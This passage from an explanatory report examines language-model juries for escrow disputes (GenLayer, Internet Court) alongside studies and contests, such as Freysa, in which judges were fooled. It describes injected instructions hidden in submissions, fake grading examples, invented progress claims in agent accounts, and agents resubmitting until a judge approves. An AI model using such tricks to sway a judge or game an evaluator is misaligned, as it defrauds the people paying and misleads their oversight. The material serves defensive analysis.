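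## GenLayer and Internet Court: a jury of language models

ERC-8183 lets one evaluator settle a job and leaves developers to add any appeal process. GenLayer is a blockchain project whose validators, the computers that check transactions, each run a language model. A few validators rule on each case by majority vote, and anyone can appeal the ruling to a larger group.

### A contract with a question inside it

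Developers write GenLayer's contracts in Python and can put plain-language questions in the code. In an introductory example from GenLayer, a wizard guards a gold coin. Ordinary code checks that the wizard still has the coin. The contract then sends a language model a prompt containing an adventurer's request and the question of whether to hand over the coin. If the model returns "true", the code records that the wizard no longer has it.

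For the $10,000 booking page, the code could hold the money and enforce the deadline, while a model would judge whether the page meets the agreed terms listed in the prompt. GenLayer's contracts can also fetch web pages and pass screenshots to a model, so the model could inspect the page directly.

GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy*, a company post from May 2025, explains that the network picks five validators at random for each transaction and makes one the leader. The leader runs the contract, puts the question to its model and proposes an answer, such as "release". The other four put the same question to their own models and vote on whether to accept the leader's answer. According to GenLayer, they submit encrypted votes and reveal them later, so they can't copy one another. The challenge window opens if a majority accepts the answer, and another leader tries if a majority rejects it.

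If no leader gets a majority, the transaction ends as "undetermined" and changes nothing in the contract. The $10,000 would stay in escrow, so the contract's developer has to add a rule for this case, such as a refund after 30 days.

The random draw favors validators who have staked more of GenLayer's token, GEN. Each needs at least 42,000 GEN, and GenLayer calculates a validator's weight in the draw as

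(0.6 × own stake + 0.4 × stake delegated by others)^0.5.

Because of the square root, doubling a stake raises its weight by only about 41%. GenLayer says this prevents large holders from dominating, but it also rewards them for splitting their stake among several validators. An owner who puts 168,000 GEN into one validator gets a weight of about 317. Splitting it into four validators with 42,000 GEN each raises the combined weight to about 635, though the owner must pay to run three more computers. An owner with a fifth of the total weight would hold at least three of the five seats in about 6% of cases.

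### When two answers count as the same

Most blockchains require every computer to reach exactly the same result, but two language models rarely explain a decision in the same words. GenLayer therefore uses what it calls the equivalence principle. The developer of each contract writes a rule for when a validator should treat the leader's answer as equivalent to its own.

The simplest useful rule compares only the decisions. In an example from GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle*, validators judging a football match must agree with the leader on the winner and the score, but their written analyses can differ. The contract then stores the leader's analysis. A developer who was refused payment would therefore read one model's reasons, which the other four did not have to agree with.

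Validators can accept a leader's number if it is within a set tolerance of their own. In one example, the tolerance for a price is 2%, because prices move between checks. A leader with a financial stake in the outcome could misstate the price by nearly 2%, which is almost $200 on a $10,000 payment.

Another example lets scores out of ten differ by one point, except that a zero must match exactly. This would be a bad rule for the booking page if the contract paid for scores of seven or more, because a validator that gave the page a six, too low for payment, would still vote to accept a leader's seven. When a contract settles something, GenLayer advises comparing the decision itself or the band a score falls in.

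For longer answers, a validator can ask its own model whether its answer and the leader's mean the same thing. Validator operators can edit the comparison prompt, so two validators with identical answers might still vote differently. In a few cases, such as summaries, a validator only checks the leader's answer against the source, without writing its own. GenLayer recommends against this method for most settlement decisions.

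The developer can also make the vote meaningless. In 2025 GenLayer advertised an option to turn off the equivalence check and trust the leader, which saves fees. It now warns in its guidance that if validators accept everything, a single malicious one can set any result. Checking only the format of the leader's answer is almost as bad, because a wrong "release" has the same format as a correct one. Someone about to deposit $10,000 therefore needs to read the contract's comparison rule as well as its prompt.

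### How an appeal enlarges the jury

Anyone can appeal during the challenge window by posting a bond. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, the network adds new validators, who first decide whether to reopen the case. If they reopen it, a new leader proposes a ruling, and the old and new validators vote on it together. If the appeal escalates, the number of validators doubles each round until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. The ruling from the last round is binding. Appellants get a reward if they were right and may lose the bond if they were wrong.

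Boorghani's *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, a repost of a news article, reports that the jury grows from five members to 11 on a first appeal. GenLayer's 2025 post and an older GenLayer page, *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*, also give an initial jury of five, though the older page says projects can choose a different number.

The size of the largest jury is less clear. TokenPost's *GenLayer Introduces AI-Powered Blockchain Court for On-Chain Dispute Resolution* describes a network of 1,000 validators, while Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents* says that a dispute can go to as many as 1,500. GenLayer's staking rules, last updated in June 2026, allow at most 1,000 active validators, so a jury of 1,500 is impossible under those rules. GenLayer's governance process can change the limit.

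Boorghani also reports that a transaction takes about 100 seconds and becomes final after 30 minutes if nobody appeals. GenLayer's *Finality* confirms that there is an appeal window and that it is longer for contracts that use a language model, but doesn't give its length. Thirty minutes is enough for a software agent that watches the contract constantly, but a human client could miss the window while asleep.

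A successful appeal can also affect other people's payments. If the network reverses one transaction, it must recompute later ones that might depend on it. For example, if two developers are paid from the same contract and the first payment is reversed on appeal, the network must recompute the second, even if nobody disputed it. Using a separate contract for each job avoids most of this recomputation. A user who can't wait can pay for all validators to rule immediately, but this works only if any earlier rulings the transaction might depend on can no longer be appealed.

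Appeals also raise the price. GenLayer's 2025 post puts the usual cost of a transaction at under a dollar, against $4,000 to $100,000 for a dispute at a human-based oracle such as UMA. But according to GenLayer's roadmap, its developers were still working on fees, penalties and rewards in early 2026, so the comparison used a price that had not been set. Even if five validators cost a dollar, or 20 cents each, a round with 1,000 would cost $200, which is more than most clients would spend on a $100 claim.

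### Five judges who are each right 85% of the time

GenLayer bases its confidence in larger juries on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each judge is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one judge. Take five judges who are each right 85% of the time. The majority is right if all five are, or four, or three:

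- all five: 0.85⁵ = 0.4437
- exactly four: 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 = 0.3915
- exactly three: 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² = 0.1382

The sum is 0.9734, so the majority is right 97.3% of the time. (The 5 and the 10 count the ways to choose which judges are right.) Using five judges instead of one cuts wrong verdicts by about four fifths, a large improvement for four extra model calls.

The theorem's result depends heavily on its two conditions, though. If all five judges make the same mistakes, the majority is right 85% of the time, the same as one judge. Real models fall somewhere between making identical errors and making independent ones. Suppose each judge is still right 85% of the time overall, but something about the evidence misleads every judge in 10% of cases, and the rest of their errors are independent.

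| Judges | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Each right 85% of the time, errors independent | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Each right 85% of the time, two thirds of errors shared | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| Each right 85% of the time, all errors shared | 85% | 85% |
| Each right 40% of the time, errors independent | 31.7% | 24.7% |

In the second row, an appeal barely helps, and even a jury of 1,000 could not do better than 90%. Kota's Kalshi experiment suggests that the second row is more realistic than the first, because the models often made the same mistakes.

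The last row shows a question that misleads most judges, perhaps because the terms contain an unusual clause. A larger jury is then more likely to be wrong than a smaller one, and the client or developer who pays for an appeal makes a bad ruling look better supported. An average accuracy of 85% can hide many such cases. They could also be common among appeals, since people have more reason to appeal difficult cases.

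GenLayer further weakens appeals by letting the original validators vote again. Its overview describes a "fresh, larger" group, but under its appeals rules the old validators stay. If all five were wrong and vote the same way again, a jury of 11 reaches the right decision only if all six newcomers are right. The chance of that is only 38%, even if the newcomers are independent and each is 85% accurate. Under the same assumptions, a majority of eleven new judges would be right 99.7% of the time. The old validators might answer correctly on the second run if their first mistake was partly due to chance, but a model that misunderstood the terms will probably misunderstand them again.

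### What validators are paid to do

GenLayer's *Validators and Validator Roles* has validators set up their own model providers and models, within the network's requirements. This could produce a varied jury or one where most members use the same cheap model. If 60% of validators picked the same model, at least three of the five members would use it in 68% of first juries. An attacker would then only need a trick that works on that model.

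Validators pay for their own model calls, which gives them an incentive to use cheap models. Suppose a validator earns 5 cents whenever it votes with the majority. A strong model costs 3 cents per case and matches the majority 95% of the time, for an average profit of 1.75 cents. A weak model costs 0.3 cents and matches it 88% of the time, for an average profit of 4.1 cents, more than twice as much.

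GenLayer officially bases rewards on "participation and correctness", and its *Economic Model* likewise promises them for validating correctly. Neither source gives a way to identify a correct ruling other than counting votes. TokenPost reports that validators are paid when their decision matches the majority. They therefore have the same incentive as Kleros's jurors to predict one another's votes. The easiest way for an operator to predict the other validators' votes is to run the same language model they do.

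A validator may do even better by running no model at all. Suppose a case has two possible verdicts, everyone else runs a model and is independently right 85% of the time, and the leader counts as one of the five votes. A validator who accepts every proposal without reading it ends up in the majority about 90% of the time, compared with about 86% for one who runs a model. Once the leader and the lazy validator are both in favor, a proposal needs only one more vote to pass, so the lazy validator often helps create the majority it is paid for joining.

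If only the other four validators vote and three must accept, careful work slightly raises the chance of a matching vote, from 81% to 86%. But at 5 cents per matching vote, the difference is worth about a quarter of a cent, which may not cover the model call. Encrypting the votes doesn't solve this problem either, because validators have to see the leader's proposal to judge it.

GenLayer takes part of a validator's stake if the validator misses the deadline for running a transaction or an appeal, but doesn't say how much. The staking rules also penalize supporting fraudulent transactions, and any penalty takes effect after a 24-hour delay. A lazy validator that always answers on time would avoid the penalty for lateness. If the leader counts as a vote, fining everyone in the minority would make careful validators pay more in fines than lazy ones.

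GenLayer has several answers to worries about its juries. Nobody can predict which validators will get a case, and the 2025 post argues that a trick is much less likely to work on several different models at once. Operators can also add filters that process a submission before the model reads it, which GenLayer calls greyboxing. TokenPost also reports an argument that appeals encourage validators to use better models. These measures are reasonable against an outsider, but they depend on validators actually choosing and running different models.

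The question is still open on the company's roadmap. The subjects listed for its second test network, Bradbury, include which model suits each contract and how to reward or punish "honest, lazy and malicious validators". One option would be to mix in cases with known answers and pay validators according to how they do on those. In some of these cases the leader would deliberately propose the wrong verdict, so a validator who accepts everything would fail them.

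### The protocols that Internet Court joins

On 10 July 2026, 27 companies launched Internet Court, an open standard for disputes between software agents. The GenLayer Foundation leads the group, which includes the cryptocurrency exchange OKX and Matter Labs, the company behind the blockchain technology GenLayer runs on. *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (The Sociable, 2026) lists the protocols that Internet Court connects, and discloses that the article includes a client of an affiliated company.

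| Stage of a deal | Protocols |
|---|---|
| Finding and identifying the other agent | ERC-7857, ERC-8004 |
| Negotiating | A2A, Google's standard for communication between agents |
| Making the contract | ERC-7710, ERC-8183, Arkhai |
| Payment and escrow | x402 (Coinbase's payment standard), MPP, APP |
| Doing the work | OpenClaw and Hermes, two agent programs |
| Checking the work and settling disputes | GenLayer, Kleros, UMA |

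Kleros and UMA are therefore alternatives to GenLayer at the last stage. A Kleros jury costs too much for very small jobs, but the client and developer of the booking page might prefer human jurors and be willing to wait. The Sociable doesn't describe a way to appeal from one of the three to another. To move a case from GenLayer's models to Kleros's jurors, an agent would have to arrange that in the contract.

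"Joining" the protocols mostly means telling an agent how to use them. SourcePulse's *internet-court-skill*, a summary of the project's code, describes a master set of instructions that directs the agent to 69 other sets, copied from 23 owners. The agents agree in advance how to settle and who will judge, and write this into their contract. Not every founding member's protocol was included, and some of the instructions require an account with the service's provider. Relying on instructions makes the standard easy to adopt, but it also exposes a deal to the weaknesses of each protocol it uses. If the contract stage uses ERC-8183 with the client as its own evaluator, the client can take the refund before any jury hears the case.

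### A case in the March version

Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026) reproduces the instructions that an earlier version gave to agents in March. Party A creates an agreement containing a statement for the jury to evaluate, guidelines for judging it and limits on the evidence. Party A also puts the money in escrow, and Party B accepts. When the work is over, each side can propose who should win. If they agree, the contract settles without calling the jury of models.

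If they disagree, either side can start a dispute. Each party submits evidence once, and GenLayer's validators return one of three verdicts: Party A, Party B or undetermined. The contract passes the case to GenLayer and receives the verdict through a bridge, software that carries messages between blockchains.

The third verdict, "undetermined," favors Party A. A sample guideline tells the jury to lean toward it when the evidence is ambiguous and explains that neither party prevails, but the contract then gives all the money to Party A. For the booking page, the client would be Party A and would ask the jury whether the page failed to meet the terms. Every unclear case would end in a refund, so the client could gain by making a clear case look confusing. The developer should charge more to cover that risk or insist on a more balanced rule.

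Evidence in this version is plain text, with no files or links. In the examples, each side can write up to 10,000 characters. The developer could paste in code or test results but couldn't show the jury the page. A fake test report would look the same as a real one. Internet Court imposed the text-only limit; GenLayer contracts can open web pages and examine images.

The instructions also give no command for appealing, and agents "never touch GenLayer directly". A losing party would have to appeal on GenLayer before the bridge sent the verdict to the other blockchain. If the bridge sends it while an appeal is still possible, the winner can withdraw the money from the escrow contract there, where GenLayer can't recompute anything. The bridge should therefore wait until the ruling is final.

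### Test rulings and real money

The March version ran on Base Sepolia, a test network, and used an imitation of the dollar token USDC that anyone could create for free, so its rulings moved no real money. Tests like these can show that the jury's verdict reaches the escrow contract. But nobody gains anything by winning fake tokens, so the tests can't show how hard people will try to fool the jury when $10,000 is at stake.

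The July launch didn't settle whether Internet Court's rulings would be binding. Le (2026), in *27 Institutions Back Internet Court for AI-Agent Disputes*, reported that the GenLayer Foundation had not confirmed this, or whether rulings could directly release escrowed money. GenLayer's roadmap had planned three test networks and a final security audit before its main network opened. Unchained's interview with Albert Castellana, who runs the company developing GenLayer, was online by September and still referred to GenLayer's launch as a future event. An agent could use Internet Court's instructions to make real payments through x402 or bring a real case to Kleros, but there is no confirmed instance of a GenLayer jury paying out real money through Internet Court.

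Some projects may be a partial exception because, according to the roadmap, they were already using GenLayer's Studio "in production". GenLayer runs the Studio centrally as a simulation of the network, so any money that moved on its verdicts would depend on one operator, not on independent validators.

The claim that GenLayer is better than existing oracles is also untested in public. The 2025 post calls it faster, cheaper and "more accurate", but gives no error rate for GenLayer or for UMA. A useful test would compare GenLayer's jury with its best single model on the same disputed cases, with independent experts deciding the right answers. If the jury did no better, parties could use that model alone and avoid paying for the other four.

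Le also asks who would be responsible when an agent trades on bad data or does something its owner never intended. The owner, the agent's developer and the protocol it used could all be at fault. The March contracts have only two parties and one pot of money, so the jury couldn't make a developer outside the agreement pay. David Riudor, who heads the GenLayer Foundation, argues that agents will disagree "at machine speed" and can't wait for ordinary courts, and The Sociable gives the average length of a US civil dispute as 344 days. Speed is useful for small jobs between two agents, but it doesn't help an owner whose loss was caused by someone who never signed the contract. GenLayer describes its service as "not a sovereign court", and Le found no legal jurisdiction behind Internet Court.

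## Freysa and tests of manipulated judges

Internet Court's test rulings moved only imitation tokens, so nobody had much reason to fool its jury. In November 2024, a public game called Freysa paid real money for fooling a language model. The model controlled a pool of cryptocurrency, players paid for each message they sent it, and anyone who persuaded it to release the pool could keep the money.

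### 482 messages

Players could read the model's instructions, which forbade it to send the money whatever anyone said. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to $4,500. The pool received 70% of every fee. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's code, reports that the pool began at $3,000 and that a timer would have started after 1,500 attempts without a winner.

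The 482nd message to Freysa, sent by one of 195 players, won the game by making the model misread its instructions, and the sender received $47,316.05. The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the payout as harm to property, although the game had invited people to try to obtain the money.

Under the published rules, 482 messages cost about $53,000, and 70% of that plus the initial $3,000 is roughly $40,000, which is most of the prize. Players paid in Ethereum's currency, so a change in its price could explain some of the rest.

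Players won later rounds too. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports a second prize of $12,920.08, won in much the same way. The fee in that round stopped rising at $20, because the first round's prices had deterred people. In the third round, a player won $20,843.04 by getting the model to say "I love you", although its instructions were hidden at first.

Alea Research describes a second model that screened messages for manipulation, and lists two more prizes of $15,632 and $6,842. The $15,632 prize was for the best meme, but the winner got it by triggering a testing feature. In a fourth round in February 2025, more than 1,200 AI "twins" of the players competed for influence and over $200,000, according to Bankless' *Freysa Act IV*.

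### What an attempt was worth

A player broke even on average if the chance of success equaled the fee divided by the prize. The first three rows below follow from the rules, and the last uses the reported fee and prize.

| Message | Fee | Prize | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $10 | $3,007 | 0.33% |
| 100th | $22 | $4,054 | 0.53% |
| 300th | $102 | $11,335 | 0.90% |
| 482nd | $449 | $47,316 | 0.95% |

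The fee rose along with the prize, which made casual guesses less attractive and carefully prepared messages more attractive. A guess with a 0.5% chance of working gained $5 on average at the start and lost about $213 at the end. A prepared message with a 5% chance gained $140 on average at the start and about $1,900 at the end. By then it made sense to spend a day or two on a single message. An escrow contract could charge a similar fee for resubmitting work, which would deter guessing but do little against someone with a good attack.

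### How the game differs from a dispute

In Freysa, the right answer was always to refuse, so a program that ignored every message would have performed perfectly. As a judge, the same program would never pay a developer who had delivered the work. Tests of a defence for a judge therefore need to measure both how many false claims it stops and how many true ones it blocks.

Nobody argued against the players, either. In a dispute over the $10,000 booking page, the client loses money if the developer's trick works, so the client has a reason to look for it.

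The players could also keep trying for as long as they were willing to pay. The model refused 481 times, then transferred the whole prize pool in response to the next message. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent, which show an automated attacker succeeding 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. A developer who can submit only once has much worse odds than Freysa's players had as a group.

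*APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest that year in which players tried to make a bank's payment agent send money to someone its policy didn't allow. The hardest level offered $5,000, and nobody won it in 853 recorded attacks. This result isn't conclusive, because even if each attack had Freysa's success rate of one in 482, there would be a 17% chance that all of them failed.

The bank also had an authorization layer separate from the model. Ordinary code can check a recipient against a list. An escrow contract already does something similar by allowing payment only to the client or the developer, but ordinary code can't determine which of the two deserves the money.

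### Instructions hidden in the work

In *Important** You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injection on five models that graded student answers. They collected 100 real answers to each of 30 questions and added text that didn't depend on the question, so a student could have prepared it before an exam. They wrote some of this text themselves and had another model refine some of it over several rounds. The rest consisted of fake grading examples in which every answer got full marks.

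On average, the added text raised the score in 56.9% of cases. The handwritten and machine-refined instructions succeeded less than 10% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the fake examples succeeded much more often. Any increase counted as a success, so these rates probably include some ordinary variation between runs. If a contract pays for a score above a pass mark, the more relevant measure is how often the text lifts a bad submission over that mark.

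*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of hidden instructions on 12 models reviewing 898 conference papers. The test used a font that showed people a harmless notice, while software extracted an instruction to review the paper favorably. Among papers that Gemini 3 Flash had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised about 76% of the scores and lifted about 71% of the papers to 8 or higher. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 9.5% and 1.8%.

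The two models' percentages cover different papers, because GPT-5.4 was much stricter and had scored nearly everything below 8. Its papers therefore needed larger increases on average to reach 8, but that doesn't explain why so few of their scores rose at all. The choice of judge evidently matters a great deal, so a contract should name a model that has done well in tests like this one.

An injection can do damage even when it fails. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that carried out tasks while reading text with hidden instructions. Only 8.4% of the attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but its score for completing the original tasks dropped from 75.0% to 52.6%. Under the March version of Internet Court, an "undetermined" verdict paid Party A, so a client who was Party A would only have had to confuse the jury to get paid.

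### Hidden instructions in research papers

Researchers had already tried to manipulate AI-assisted peer review in practice. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv that contained hidden instructions in July 2025. Some instructions only asked for a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for evaluating the paper.

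One excuse was that the instructions were traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The study rejects this because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. A trap could just as well have made the AI insert an unusual but harmless word, which would have identified the reviewer without making the review more favorable.

It is doubtful that the instructions helped anyone. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested some of them on a language model and found that it gave the paper a very high rating even without them. The model also mentioned weaknesses in its review despite an instruction not to. Elsevier bans AI from peer review, so a reviewer who follows its policy would never show a model the text, while Springer Nature allows limited use.

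The machine-learning conference ICLR now treats hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, according to Li, Xiong and colleagues. A marketplace could copy this by taking the bond of anyone who submits them. White text with instructions to approve the work has few innocent explanations, so this kind of cheating is easier to prove than most. The marketplace would still need to know who inserted the text, because a client could plant it in material that the developer has to reuse.

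### Confidence and empty phrases

A submission can win approval without giving the judge any instruction. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which some submissions contained only a punctuation mark or the opening words of an explanation. Judges that were supposed to check answers approved these up to 80% of the time. This fault is unlikely to decide a $10,000 dispute in which someone looks at the work, but it could lead a marketplace for $5 jobs to pay for thousands of empty files.

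Extra training seems to fix much of this problem. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) tested judges trained to resist such cues against an attacker that adapts its attempts to each judge. The attacker got no false approvals from two of the judges and 18 in 685 attempts from a third. One of the two zero results comes from only 50 attempts, so that judge's true rate could still be several percent. Some of the 18 successful attempts imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt, which the training wasn't meant to address.

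Ordinary changes in style have smaller effects. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. An increase like that could decide a case close to the pass mark. Such rewriting would also be hard to punish, because developers are entitled to describe their work well.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) separated style from substance more carefully. Nine models judged whether a software agent had completed tasks on the web, such as booking a hotel. The models saw the agent's actions, screenshots of the pages and the agent's written account of what it was doing. The researchers rewrote only the account. Making its tone more confident typically increased wrong approvals by 5 to 10 percentage points.

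### False and incomplete evidence

In *Gaming the Judge*, inventing progress misled model judges more than sounding confident did. In one task, an agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. When the agent's account was rewritten to include a false claim that it had selected the 30th, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success, even though its input included the record of the click. Across the tasks, invented progress raised GPT-4o's rate of wrong approvals by about 27 percentage points and reversed 42% of its correct rejections. When written captions replaced the screenshots, 33% were still reversed, so misreading the images is at most part of the problem.

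For the booking page, the equivalent would be a false statement in the delivery note that every card payment succeeded, next to a log that includes a failed payment. A judge may believe the statement even though the log contradicts it.

A model that resists hidden instructions may still accept false facts. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents from material supplied by others. Attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions succeeded 30% of the time, but it accepted falsified content every time. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded much less often, at an average rate of 10.7%, and four types of attack had rates between 0% and 5%. If falsification was the only other type and all five counted equally, the model accepted about 45% of the falsified content. These models were writing documents, not deciding disputes, but a judge that summarizes the evidence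 before ruling could make the same mistake.

A party can also mislead a judge by leaving something out. The judges in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* relied on an incomplete record even when its only claim, that it listed no replacement for a document, was true. When the record was labeled unverified, three of the four judges mostly went back to reading the texts. The developer of the booking page could similarly leave out the tests that failed. The judge's prompt should therefore describe the submitted results as the developer's own selection, and the contract should list the tests that must be included.

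False evidence already reaches human judges. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identifies more than 1,000 court filings with fake citations generated by language models. Many of the lawyers may just have failed to check them. An honest party can also give a judge false evidence, and a penalty for deliberate fraud won't prevent that.

### Warnings and filters

The easiest defence is to mark the submission as evidence and tell the judge not to follow instructions inside it. Li, Filippov and colleagues found that these warnings changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%. The warnings reduced the success rate of handwritten instructions on Gemini 3 Flash from roughly 88% to 56%, which is far too high for a judge that releases money.

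The position of the warning may matter. In the small model Qwen3-4B, a warning placed before the student's answer cut the model's attention to the injected instruction by 54.5%, while warnings after the answer cut it by about 30%. Attention is a number inside the model that measures how heavily it draws on each part of the text. It is only loosely related to the verdict, but putting the warning first takes no extra effort.

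A separate guard model, which looks for injected text before the judge sees it, worked better. One called PIGuard cut the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Flash to 22%. PIGuard missed more than a fifth of the submissions with fake grading examples, and another guard missed almost all of them.

The published accuracy figures imply that PIGuard also flagged around 0.4% of honest answers. If 100 of 10,000 jobs contained an attack, the guard would catch between 78 and 94 of them and also flag about 40 honest jobs, so roughly a third of the flagged developers would be innocent. A flag should therefore send the job to a person, or at least to a second judge that receives a cleaned copy, rather than trigger an automatic refund.

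Software can also compare the text a person sees with the text it extracts from the file. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper about AI-written peer reviews, describes a tool called PhantomLint that does this by reading an image of the page. It could expose white text and misleading fonts, but not false claims in the visible text. It also depends on how accurately it reads the image, and it can take a lot of computing to run on many documents.

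Warnings about false claims have a larger drawback. In *Gaming the Judge*, telling GPT-4o not to trust the agent's account reduced the increase in wrong approvals from 27 to 18 percentage points. But strong warnings like this, or removing the account altogether, also made judges reject 10 to 20 percentage points more of the successful work. If 20 of 100 jobs are failures with false accounts, cutting wrong approvals by nine points prevents about two wrong payments, but rejecting 10 points more of the other 80 leaves eight more developers unpaid. If both errors are equally harmful, the warning is worthwhile only when more than half of the jobs are failures with false accounts.

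Asking GPT-4o for 32 votes instead of four removed only about a tenth of the effect of invented progress. The votes came from the same model, and most were evidently based on the same false statement.

### Several different judges

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested attacks on single judges and on panels of different models. Their strongest attack succeeded 43% to 74% of the time against single judges, but only 27% of the time against a panel of five and 19% against a panel of seven. They also found that attacks were less effective when a judge compared two submissions than when it scored one. A judge could compare submissions in a design contest, but not in a dispute over a single booking page.

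A panel of judges, like GenLayer's juries, helps only if its members are usually right. If an attack has a 35% chance of fooling each of seven judges independently, it fools a majority 20% of the time. The low rates for panels therefore suggest that an attack developed for one model often failed on the others. The study names only five judge models, so its panels of seven either repeated some or included others. All five are now old, and the newer models in the grading and reviewing experiments differ widely in how easily they are fooled.

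An attacker who knows which models are on a panel of judges would start with the most resistant one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models working as agents, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Adding weak judges to a strong one may therefore give the attacker more votes, and a panel of three resistant models could be safer than a varied panel of seven.

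### Attackers who know the defence

A contract's prompt and choice of model are often public, so an attacker can test attacks on them in advance. Most of the defences above were tested against attacks that had not been adapted to beat them.

| Defence | What happened | Cost | Attacker adapted to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about instructions (Li, Filippov and colleagues) | Success on Gemini 3 Flash fell from about 88% to 56% | Honest scores changed by under 1% | No |
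| PIGuard filter (Li, Filippov and colleagues) | Success on Gemini 3 Flash fell to 22% | An extra model; some honest work flagged | No |
| Warning about false accounts (*Gaming the Judge*) | Extra wrong approvals by GPT-4o fell from 27 to 18 points | More good work rejected | No |
| Mixed panel of seven (Maloyan and Namiot) | Strongest attack succeeded 19% of the time | Seven model calls | Not clearly |
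| Extra training (*AdvJudge-Zero*) | 0 successes on two judges, 18 in 685 attempts on a third | Training each judge | Yes |

Li, Filippov and colleagues gave some defences an advantage by describing the attacks to the grader in advance, whereas in a public contract the attacker can read the defence first. Maloyan and Namiot's strongest attack adapted to a model's responses, but they don't report tuning it against a whole panel. The 22% and 19% are better read as estimates of what careless attackers can achieve than as limits on what determined ones could.

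### Checking the evidence itself

A judge that can open the booking page and make a test payment doesn't have to rely on the delivery note. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes that marketplaces make a provider's payment depend on evidence from outside its own report, such as hidden tests, records of the program running or a later audit. People could still read persuasive text, but it wouldn't automatically count as official evidence. This rule removes most of the reward for a well-written lie, unless the provider can tamper with the outside source, as someone may have done with the Paris thermometer.

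A program can test whether a payment goes through, but checking a source is harder. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that an automatic checker agreed with human reviewers on only 46% of a sample of citations. The checker couldn't tell an invented work from one missing from its databases, or decide whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers added a language model with web search to judge the doubtful cases. Because that model reads web pages written by strangers, it could encounter injected text.

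### Letting the other party answer

A court would normally show each side's evidence to the other. None of the experiments above included an opponent who could reply, so they don't measure how much this would help. It should help most against false factual claims. For example, the client can try to pay on the booking page and report that the payment fails, which a judge reading only the developer's account might never discover.

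The client should receive the exact text that the model receives, along with the page as people see it, because someone looking only at a page with a misleading font would find nothing wrong. The client's reply could also contain injected instructions, so it needs the same filters as the developer's evidence. The judge should check the reply's factual claims instead of choosing the better writer, because a confident wrong argument can persuade a model, as Kota suspected in the debate experiment.

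Disclosure also has a commercial cost, because a client who sees 500 restaurant addresses before the ruling has the product whether or not the provider gets paid. For work that is easy to copy, the provider could show the client a random sample of 20 addresses and give the judge the whole list. If 10% of the addresses were invented, the sample would include at least one about 88% of the time.

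## Agents that adapt to the evaluator

In the previous section's tests, people deliberately tried to fool the judges. A seller's agent can also come to satisfy the judge at the buyer's expense without anyone planning an attack. Its owner only has to reward approvals, by training the agent on past verdicts, letting it try many versions of a job or letting it copy work that earned money. Even if no agent learns anything, clients who rehire the agents with the most approvals will gradually fill the market with agents whose work the judge tends to approve. Earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring is called reward hacking.

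### Fifty versions of one bad page

Take a judge that wrongly accepts 2% of bad submissions, with each mistake independent of the others. The owner of a developer's agent tells it to keep revising the booking page until the judge approves. The agent submits 50 versions, none of which can take a card payment. The chance that the judge rejects all of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%, so the chance that at least one passes is

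1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 63.6%.

The agent needn't have looked for a weakness. It may only have changed the layout and reworded the delivery note until the money arrived.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. If the judge rejected every version of half the bad pages and accepted 4% of the versions of the other half, its average error rate would still be 2%. The chance of at least one approval in 50 attempts would fall to 43.5%, which is still far too high for a $10,000 payment.

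Limiting attempts would help, but honest developers sometimes need a second one. In the table, the judge is also assumed to wrongly reject 10% of good submissions, again independently.

| Attempts allowed | Bad work gets approved | Good work never gets approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18.3% | Almost never |
| 50 | 63.6% | Almost never |

Two or three attempts give honest developers nearly all the benefit of resubmission. ERC-8183 allows only one, which in this example would leave one good developer in ten unpaid. Extra attempts don't help a developer whose work the judge rejects for the same mistaken reason every time, so a contract with a low limit also needs a way for the developer to reach a person.

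A fee for each attempt makes blind resubmission unprofitable if it exceeds the attempt's expected payoff. For a bad $10,000 page with a 2% chance of being accepted, that payoff is $200. With a fee of about $200, an honest developer, who needs 1.11 attempts on average, would pay about $222. Making the first attempt free cuts that to about $22 and gives a cheat only one free try. The fee shouldn't go to the evaluator, who would then earn more by rejecting good work.

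### Rehearsing against a published judge

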